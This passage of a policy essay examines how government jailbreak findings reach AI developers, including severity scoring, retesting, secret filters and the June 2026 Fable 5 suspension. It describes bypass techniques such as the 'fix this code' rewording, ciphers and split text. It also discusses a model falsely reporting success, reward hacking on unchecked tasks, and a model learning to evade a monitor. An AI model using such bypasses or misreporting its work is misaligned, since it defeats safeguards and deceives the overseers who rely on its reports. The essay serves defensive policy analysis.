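| Discoverability | One tester found it in a week, and nobody has published it | 0 or 2 |

The total is 8 or 10 out of 16, which seems to put the trick between the two extremes that *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) picks out from Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that turns off safety behaviour across many kinds of attack is a CJS-4, and a harmless database attack from common tutorials is a CJS-0.

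The discoverability score is uncertain because of a flaw in the draft. A week of ordinary testing suggests a middling score. But the draft gives a zero to any technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, which includes every classified finding, even though the reporter's silence doesn't stop other people from finding the same technique. It would be better to score how long a stranger would take to find it, regardless of the government's silence. If somebody posted the technique online, the score would rise to 4 and the total to 12.

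Capability gain also changes with time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell in December 2021, before other tools could, would have been severe. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak would score zero. Scoring jailbreaks this way is sensible when deciding what to fix first, but if two developers each have a chatbot that writes the same attack code, each can point to the other's chatbot and rate its own jailbreak CJS-0.

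The scale could be especially useful for classified findings, because an agency may be able to send four numbers when it can't send the details behind them. But an official might decide that even a capability score reveals too much about the government's benchmark for hacking ability, which is classified.

Software companies have rated flaws from 0 to 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System for nearly two decades. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* points out that those ratings leave out whether anyone is exploiting a flaw and what the affected machine does, and that CISA no longer bases federal repair deadlines on them. Anthropic's scale has a similar gap. A jailbreak of a customer service chatbot is much less dangerous than the same jailbreak of an agent that can control a company's live systems.

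The newsletter's author also objects to AI companies owning a scale that rates their own products, and would prefer to move it to a body such as OWASP, a software security organisation with its own rating system. The author helped found that project and admits to being biased. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November the Frontier Model Forum proposed a system for grading jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. Those criteria closely match three of Anthropic's. An industry body is a better owner than a single company, but its members still make the models being rated.

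Anthropic has promised to start work immediately on temporary measures for problems rated in the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that attackers are using to do devastating damage to power grids. It has not published deadlines for the less severe classes.

### How fast the repairs went in 2025

The best public evidence on speed comes from the tests that CAISI and UK AISI ran with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025. The published findings were unclassified, so they show roughly how well the process can work when secrecy doesn't interfere.

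CAISI studied an early version of ChatGPT Agent to learn how it worked, then attacked the released product. It also used ChatGPT Agent to help find the flaws, which OpenAI fixed within one business day.

UK AISI's work with OpenAI took longer, running from May to August. Its testers looked for universal jailbreaks of the company's protections against biological weapons. They attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and they attacked it again. By the end, developing a successful attack set off so many of the system's alarms that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker's account first.

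| Finding | Repair | Published repair time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, combined with a hijacking technique | Fix to the product | One business day |
| OpenAI: more than a dozen reports on biological safeguards | Changes to the product, to enforcement and to the training of classifiers | None for individual reports |
| Anthropic: false claims that a human had reviewed the material | Patch | None |
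| Anthropic: a universal jailbreak that encoded the exchange | Redesigned safeguards | None |
| Anthropic: requests disguised with ciphers or swapped characters | Better detection of disguised text | None |
| Anthropic: harmful text split into innocent-looking pieces | Targeted changes to the filters | None |
| Anthropic: a universal jailbreak that an automated system built up from a weaker one | Still under way in September 2025 | None |

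The one-day repair is the only one with a published time, and it was for an attack that relied partly on conventional security flaws. Redesigning the safeguards would probably take longer. OpenAI's account leaves out whether CAISI tested the repair.

Nearly all the detail comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which had good reason to publicise a success. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credits CAISI's research with concrete improvements but refers readers to the companies' posts for details. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* also refers readers to those posts, and adds that the testers benefited from seeing non-public tools and details of the safeguards.

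Anthropic gave the testers documents on how its safeguards worked, a list of known weaknesses and live scores from its classifiers, and the two sides were in daily contact during critical phases. This access probably made the reports much more useful, because a tester could see which filter had let a prompt through and tell the right engineer. A tester on an isolated secret network may have only the chatbot's answers, so her report would be less detailed even if her agency released it in full.

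### Repairs that only hide the problem

A better filter is a proper fix for a jailbreak, because the weakness is usually in the filter. When the problem is unintended behaviour by the model, a filter may hide the symptom without fixing the cause. Suppose a model in a secret test tells its supervisor that a failed job succeeded. The developer could add a monitor that checks such claims against the computer's logs and blocks the false ones. Users would benefit from seeing fewer false claims, but the model would still tend to make them, perhaps where there are no logs to check. And if the developer trained the model to stop setting off the monitor, the model might learn to make false claims that the monitor can't catch.

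The alignment team has to find out why the model does it. They would usually recreate the behaviour on the company's own computers and change one thing at a time, such as the wording of the instructions or the number of failures before the model gives up. They could also search the training tasks for ones that rewarded something similar. If the model got full marks for announcing success on tasks that nobody checked, they could correct those tasks and retrain it. This could easily take months, so it makes sense to run the monitor in the meantime, as long as nobody records the finding as fixed.

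### Retesting and closing the finding

The people who found a flaw should test the repair, because they know which variations nearly worked. Anthropic has said it will give the government the new safeguards it builds after significant jailbreaks, so that officials can test them independently. It did this in June after the Fable 5 bypass, and CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards.

The number of attempts needed depends on what the retest has to show. If an attack used to work half the time, five failures in a row are decent evidence that something has changed, since an unrepaired system would produce them only about 3% of the time. Showing that the attack now works less than 1% of the time takes about 300 failures in a row, and an automated test can make that many attempts in an afternoon.

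Fixes are harder to check on long tasks because each run might take hours. In UK AISI's July tests, 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 went wrong, or about 21%. After a fix, 13 runs without a failure would suggest an improvement, but showing a failure rate below 1% would still take about 300. The tester should also vary the task, because the developer may have trained the model on something very like the original.

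A persistent attacker may get through even if a safeguard rarely fails. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. If exactly 1% of attempts got through, and each were independent, somebody who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Anthropic says the few responses that do get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. A retest should also include ordinary questions, because a chatbot that refused everything would pass any test of its safeguards, and the new classifier blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

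A finding could reasonably be closed once the agency and the developer agree that the original trick and its obvious variations fail and that ordinary requests still work. Closing it can't mean that the chatbot is safe from all jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber reports that Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, proved in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt. The developer should then retest the original trick on every new model, since retraining can undo an old fix. Charnock and colleagues want outside evaluators inside the companies continuously, partly to check that fixes last.

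Good records would also show how long each step took. Anthropic's public ledger of flaws in other people's software could serve as a template. Before telling the software's maintainer about a flaw, Anthropic publishes only a date and a hash, a string of characters calculated from the text of the finding. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the text, but anyone who later sees the text can check that it matches. Anthropic adds the status and severity after it sends the report, and names the project when the disclosure period ends.

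On the day the tester files her report, an agency could publish a hash of the report's unclassified version. It would have to add random characters to the text before hashing it, so that nobody could guess a short text and check the guess against the hash. After the repair, the agency could release the text and the random characters, and outsiders could verify the hash and see how long the agency had held the report. If the agency objects that the number of hashes reveals how many findings it has, it could give the hashes to the congressional intelligence committees instead.

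### When the developer gets only a score

Sometimes the agency can't share even an invented example. If the test is an exam on weapons design, the questions themselves may be secret. The agency can still check the developer's fix by asking the chatbot the questions again and reporting a score, such as "the chatbot handled 285 of 300 questions safely".

The agency has to run this test on its own classified computers, because questions sent to the ordinary chatbot would pass through the developer's servers. The developer must therefore deliver both the model and its filters to the agency for every round of testing.

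A score reveals very little. There are 301 possible scores, from 0 to 300, so one round reveals at most log₂ 301, or about 8.2 bits of information, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The full list of which questions passed would be 300 bits, so the developer would need at least 37 rounds to work it out from scores alone. In practice each round reveals even less, only about 4 bits if the developer already expects a score near 95%.

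But one bit may be enough to confirm a guess. Suppose an engineer adds a filter for one alloy, changes nothing else, and sees the score rise from 285 to 291. He can reasonably infer that about six of the questions concern that alloy. Before the agency releases another score, it should ask what the developer changed between rounds.

The score is also imprecise. If the 300 questions are a random sample of those the agency cares about, the margin of error at 95% is

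1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 300) ≈ 0.025

or about 2.5 percentage points either way. The true rate could be anywhere from about 92.5% to 97.5%. If one filter scores 93% and its replacement scores 96% on a fresh set of questions, the difference could easily be luck. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 1,800 questions, and people with clearances would have to write them all.

The engineer will mostly want to know what the 15 failures had in common. They might be scattered harmlessly, or they might all concern the most dangerous step. The agency could help him a lot by reporting separate scores for five topics of 60 questions each, but this would reveal up to 30 bits of information and increase the margin of error for each topic to about 5.5 percentage points.

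Another option is to ask each question both plainly and with the jailbreak. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) uses pairs like this to test eight open-weight systems across eleven kinds of hazard. If the chatbot refuses the plain questions but answers the disguised ones, the engineer knows that the filter can recognise the subject but fails when the jailbreak disguises it. MLCommons, an industry group that writes AI benchmarks, withholds the working details of its attacks but lets independent reviewers examine them under controlled conditions. A developer that receives only a score should ask for similar access, because otherwise it can't tell whether the agency graded the answers correctly.

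### How a fix can fit the test

Repeated rounds make the score less trustworthy. Suppose the safeguards team submits 20 versions of its filter, and each has an independent 95% chance of handling any question safely. Their scores will differ by luck alone, and the best of the 20 will score about 97% on average. The team will naturally keep the best one and report an improvement of two points, but that version would still average 95% on new questions.

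This can happen without anyone cheating. Each time the engineer keeps a change because the score went up, he fits the filter a little more closely to those 300 questions. He may also be fitting it to the writing habits of the people who wrote them. If they were all physicists who write in full sentences, the filter could become very good at catching questions written that way and still miss a teenager's question written in slang.

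Using new questions for each round would solve most of the problem, but they are expensive. A cheaper method is to split the questions into a working set, which the agency uses for the early rounds, and a final set, which it uses once. The agency can also limit the number of rounds, or report only whether the filter passed. A pass or fail result reveals at most one bit, so five rounds reveal at most five bits. The engineer would learn almost nothing about what to fix, so this method suits a final check better than the repair.

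### Filters that the developer never sees

In network security, the US government has used secrets on companies' behalf without showing them to the companies. The Department of Homeland Security did this through Enhanced Cybersecurity Services, a programme that grew out of a 2011 Pentagon trial with defence contractors. The department gave classified signs of hacking, including internet addresses that hackers were using, to a few telecommunications companies with clearances and secure facilities. Those companies used the signs to filter their customers' email and block connections to harmful sites, and the customers never saw the secret list. A 2013 executive order extended the programme to all critical infrastructure. It is unclear whether the programme still accepts customers, so it is more useful as a design to copy than as a service a developer could join.

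A cleared company could do the same for a chatbot. It would hold the secret indicators, check conversations against them and tell the developer which conversations to block. The agency wouldn't have to rewrite the finding, so protection could begin within days.

A secret filter works less well for conversations than for internet addresses. An address only has to be matched against a list, but a filter for dangerous chemistry has to judge what somebody means and will sometimes be wrong. The developer couldn't correct the mistake or explain to the customer why the filter had blocked him. Users could still learn about the secret by seeing which questions the chatbot refused.

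Privacy is the larger problem, because a government contractor would be reading people's conversations with a chatbot and comparing them with a secret list. The developer could reduce the loss of privacy by forwarding just the conversations that its own unclassified filter had flagged. In the earlier example of 100,020 conversations about nuclear subjects, the contractor would then see only 3,719 at the higher false alarm rate. However, the secret filter could never catch anything the developer's filter had missed.

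Such a filter also leaves the model unchanged, and the alignment team learns nothing from it. It seems easiest to justify as an emergency measure for weapons knowledge while someone prepares a version of the finding that the developer can use.

### Research centres as go-betweens

Someone with a security clearance could instead help the developer fix the model. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, Mingyan Liu's October 2026 proposal for the Federation of American Scientists, would bring in federally funded research and development centres, which do research for the government under long-term agreements. Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch an error. The Pentagon would appoint qualified centres as independent assessors, and federal agencies would still make the final decision.

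The proposal names four centres, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure buildings, cleared technical staff and government contracts. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess.

Liu proposes that the centres assess the government's tests, but they could also carry findings to developers. A centre's staff could read the tester's full report, try the trick on the current chatbot and write a harmless example for the tester's agency to approve. They could then work through the example with the engineer and rerun the secret questions on the repaired chatbot. They might also be able to tell him that his filter misses questions phrased as history homework, if the agency cleared that one sentence. That would teach him far more than a score of 285. Carnegie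 Mellon's institute would be a natural choice, since its CERT Coordination Center has been passing reports of flaws to software companies since 1988.

The centres are more independent of the developers than of the government. Liu counts their existing relationships with the agencies that run the benchmark as an advantage, and those relationships do help with handling secrets. But a centre that depends on Pentagon contracts may hesitate to tell the NSA that its test is wrong or that it has kept a finding too long. A developer in a legal fight with the Pentagon may not want to give its filters to a Pentagon contractor. Sponsorship by the Commerce or Energy Department would help with both problems.

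Using a go-between also takes time, as Liu acknowledges. Under the 30-day assumption used earlier, if going through a research centre adds two weeks, somebody else has about a 28% chance of finding a jailbreak first. For the maintenance-log trick, the tester should just send her two paragraphs. A centre would be much more useful for a weapons exam that the agency plans to repeat with every new model, or for a long secret transcript that an alignment team can't read but needs somebody to explain.

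## When the order arrives without the evidence: the Fable 5 suspension of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models because of a safeguard bypass, and at first gave the company no written description of it. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found the bypass in a publicly available product, so nobody needed a clearance or a tearline to discuss it. But officials acted on national security grounds and told Anthropic very little, as they might after a classified test.

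### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to vetted Glasswing partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its filters passed risky requests to a weaker model, Opus 4.8.

The Amazon researchers got past those filters by rewording a request. Katie Moussouris, a vulnerability disclosure specialist, read their paper at Anthropic's invitation and describes it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable open-source code with known flaws, and new code with flaws they had planted, and asked it to "review the code for security issues". Fable refused, but when they asked it to "fix this code", it did. They then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that test whether the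 patches work. Anthropic adds that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Amazon promptly told Anthropic, but the White House seems to have heard almost by accident. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites two unnamed sources who say that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass on Thursday 11 June during a call about something else. Officials encouraged him to call the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) includes a different version, from an unnamed source who told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials.

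At about 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June, officials phoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. According to unnamed people on the company's side, the officials cited a national security threat and would not explain it. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone.

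That night Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the concern and that the government had so far offered only "verbal evidence" of a narrow bypass.

The letter gave a reason, but not enough detail for an engineer to repair a filter. Reuters obtained a copy, and its article in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, reports that Lutnick feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he did not explain which military uses the models made possible.

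### How the models came back

Anthropic flew senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend, and they met officials almost every day, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday 16 June. On Friday 26 June Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). These partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable 5 stayed offline while the Pentagon and the NSA considered it. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and the public could use Fable 5 again on 1 July.

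The model with fewer safeguards therefore returned first, which makes sense if officials cared most about who was using it. It is less clear why a bypass of Fable's filters should have taken Mythos 5 offline, since Mythos 5 never had most of those filters. An earlier quarrel over who could use Mythos may explain it. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the administration had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company cut off a global telecommunications firm soon after the government asked.

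### The competing accounts

Most of what the public knows about the phone calls comes from anonymous sources. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) gives the officials' side at its angriest. *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026), a New York Times article published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, gives more of the company's side. Two people on the government's side spoke publicly. David Sacks, who had recently left his post as White House AI czar but still advised the administration, posted his version online. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, answered questions in Congress in July (S&P Global, 2026).

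| Point in dispute | Anthropic's side | The government's side |
|---|---|---|
| Whether officials accepted the launch | The company told Axios that it had explicit approval. An unnamed source close to it told Axios only that the government did not object. | An unnamed official told Axios that the administration tried and failed to get the release paused. |
| How Anthropic took the warning | Unnamed people told the New York Times, whose article The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted, that it asked for details and was happy to discuss the concern. | Sacks, on the record, says its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. An unnamed source says the company denied that the issue was real. |
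| How serious the bypass was | On the record: it was narrow, and weaker models could do the same. | Unnamed sources: it opened parts of Mythos that threaten national security. |
| What the order rested on | On the record: a report Anthropic believed to be the basis, and verbal evidence. | Kessler, on the record: the government's own evaluation of the risks, and not "a phone call". |

The first dispute may be partly a misunderstanding. The official who mentioned a pause said the request came after Amazon's warning, and so may have meant Friday's calls, when the models were already out. Executive Order 14409 had set up only a voluntary review, so there was no formal approval to give, and Anthropic may have taken silence for consent. Officials also complained that Anthropic knew someone could jailbreak the model and released it anyway, but Anthropic had said publicly at the launch that perfect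 resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible.

Anthropic has the better evidence on how serious the bypass was. It found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the same exploit demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weaker models. Several unnamed officials also told the Times that Amazon's document was misleading, because OpenAI's best model had the same capabilities. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls, although Moussouris appears to have been the only outside expert who had read the paper.

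An attacker could still use the technique to look for targets, because a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, as Kahn (2026) explains in *‘Fix this code’*. The government's best argument is that someone who got fully past Fable's filters would reach Mythos, whereas someone who gets past GPT-5.5's filters reaches only GPT-5.5. An official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because they did not exceed the bar Mythos had set. On this view, even a small hole in Fable's filters was alarming because somebody might widen it.

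The obvious test was whether anyone could use the same wording to get help with a task only Mythos could do, such as linking several flaws into a complete attack. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability. If the government ran this test and got a different result, it has not published it.

Kessler's testimony leaves the matter open. He said assessing models was CAISI's job, but people briefed on the discussions told the Times that the Commerce Department's pre-launch testing had revealed no significant concerns. Officials may have run new tests in the day between Jassy's call and the letter, or Kessler may have meant an evaluation of foreign misuse in general. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, and said the rules did not require them to.

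### A repair with a cost

Anthropic's new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. The first version apparently did not satisfy the government. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) cites an unnamed US official who said Anthropic's engineers came to Washington hoping to show that they had already solved the problem. CAISI and the NSA told them the changes weren't good enough, and the company made more.

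Anthropic says the CAISI researchers who tested its old and new safeguards agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". That is hard to reconcile with the official's account that CAISI rejected the improved version. Both accounts of CAISI's opinion are second-hand, and they could concern different questions, such as how well the safeguards worked overall and how well they stopped this one trick.

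Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model worse for defenders. She was partly right. The classifier stops the technique, but it also flags innocent requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic itself describes what Amazon's researchers obtained as routine defensive work.

The 99% figure also overstates the benefit. Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the same flaws, so a user the classifier redirects to it may well get the same answer. The repair is useful mainly if the technique could have led to something only Fable can do.

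### The engineers the order locked out

Under American export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Lutnick's order therefore covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), a later Times article in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that the order cut off some of the engineers who had developed the model.

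The government wanted a repair but had barred some of the people most able to make it. How much this slowed the work isn't public. A classifier is a separate system, so a foreign engineer could perhaps have helped build one but could not have tested it on Fable.

The law may be strongest against exactly these engineers. The Harvard Law Review essay doubts that answering a customer's prompt "releases" a model's technology, because the customer never sees the weights, but it accepts that giving an employee the weights probably does. A court might well rule for a Canadian customer but against the Canadian researcher who could retrain the model. Lutnick could have avoided the problem by exempting existing employees who were working on the fix.

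The shutdown also affected the government's own experts. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) cites two unnamed people who said parts of the NSA had lost access to Mythos 5, though the agency may have kept earlier versions.

### Where the handover broke down

Amazon's report reached the developer without trouble. It reached the government through a chief executive, who took it to the Treasury Secretary, though the natural recipient was CAISI, which had an agreement with Anthropic to test its models. CAISI's staff could have compared the result with other models and called the engineers they already knew. The public record does not show whether anyone consulted them before the letter went out.

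Officials then passed on a demand without the finding behind it, so Anthropic had to infer which report had alarmed them. It seems to have guessed correctly, but only because Amazon had already sent it a copy. If the finding had come from a classified test, Anthropic would have had no report from which to infer the problem.

The deadline was also too short for a repair. Officials reportedly asked Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the models within 90 minutes. Security experts told the Financial Times that a fix of this type would take weeks of research, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*. In practice, the company could only withdraw the models or refuse.

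It was also unclear what would end the order. One US official told the Financial Times that patching the jailbreak could be enough. Another told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its national security systems. Lutnick's letter concerned foreign military intelligence. Anthropic's engineers could work on the jailbreak but could do little about the government's systems or foreign military intelligence.

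The later stages went better. Once engineers from both sides were meeting daily, they produced a fix, which government testers tried and the company then revised. The process took 18 days, which is slow compared with OpenAI's one-day fix to ChatGPT Agent but reasonable for a new classifier that several agencies had to approve.

### What a written report could have changed

Amazon had already written most of what an official would have needed to send. The official could have attached its paper to a single page listing the version of Fable, the other models the government had tried, the government's concern and the repair it would accept. The line about other models might have been the most useful, because someone would have had to give GPT-5.5 the same code to fill it in. That test should take no more than an afternoon, and it would probably have shown that GPT-5.5 could do the same thing.

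A written report would also have helped Anthropic's rivals, if the government had sent them a version. OpenAI was negotiating over the release of GPT-5.6 at the time and could not see what the government was asking of Anthropic, according to an unnamed source cited by Axios.

There may have been secret evidence too. Nolan cites a Semafor report, based on unnamed sources, that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the bypass. Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access with the company. If the suspicion was well founded, officials may have had good reason to hide its source. They could still have told Anthropic that they had reason to think a foreign group was using the technique. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and its staff could have started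 searching that data the same evening.

A government report repeating the finding in Amazon's paper would not have settled the argument over severity, because Anthropic had already read the paper and thought the finding minor. The report also would not have removed the distrust caused by the telecommunications firm and the Pentagon's break with Anthropic.

*Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence* (Uren, 2026) puts much of the blame on Anthropic. Uren thinks technical arguments were never going to move this administration, and that when officials ask a company to reassess its guardrails it should "just say yes". This is sensible advice about a request to reassess, which is a small burden, and Anthropic ended up building the classifier anyway. It is harder to apply to a demand to withdraw a product within 90 minutes for reasons the caller won't give. Uren would prefer formal assessments to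 a system that relies on calls from Amazon's chief executive.

### Whether there was time

A defender of the order could reply that officials should not wait for paperwork in an emergency. If they honestly believed that three ordinary words gave the public access to a powerful hacking tool, they had reason to fear that somebody might use it while they were writing.

The risk of waiting depends on how quickly others would find the jailbreak. Under the earlier assumption that somebody else finds half of all jailbreaks within 30 days, the chance of that happening in four hours, roughly the time between the first phone call and the letter, is about 0.4%. But 30 days is too long here, because programmers type "fix this code" into chatbots all day. With a half-life of one day the chance is about 11%, and plenty of people had probably used the technique already without realising it was a jailbreak,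 so if the danger was real, officials were right to hurry.

But haste doesn't explain the missing report. The government had about a day after Jassy's call, and the models stayed online until 10 p.m. on Friday. More importantly, an official can stop a model first and explain afterwards. If Lutnick had sent his letter on Friday evening and the technical page on Saturday morning, he would have lost no time, and Anthropic's engineers would have known what to work on before they boarded the plane. It is not public whether the company ever received a written finding from the government.

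A mistaken emergency order also does harm. This one took the model away from people who were using it to repair their own software, and it may discourage future warnings. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, said in Nolan's article that developers might become less open with the government. Outside researchers could become less open too. An Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues were joking that their company had "snitched".

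### What Anthropic promised afterwards

When the controls ended, Anthropic published commitments to the government. It promised to give officials early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, with its technical staff available during testing. It will tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share its threat intelligence reports before publication, and take part in the clearinghouse for software flaws. It also promised computing power and dedicated teams for joint research, and work on a common industry standard alongside the severity scale for jailbreaks.

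Lutnick's letter of 30 June describes the deal more briefly. It is addressed to Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown, who had led much of the negotiation. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to bring back the controls if circumstances change or the company breaks its commitments. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, notes that the letter sets no criteria for bringing them back and gives Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

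Relations did improve. In September Lutnick told Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) that the administration trusted Anthropic because "they've done what we asked".

All the published promises to share information are promises by the company to share it with the government. They make it more likely that officials will find the next bypass themselves, before a model's release and perhaps in a classified test. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor the published terms of Lutnick's letter require those officials to describe their findings in writing.
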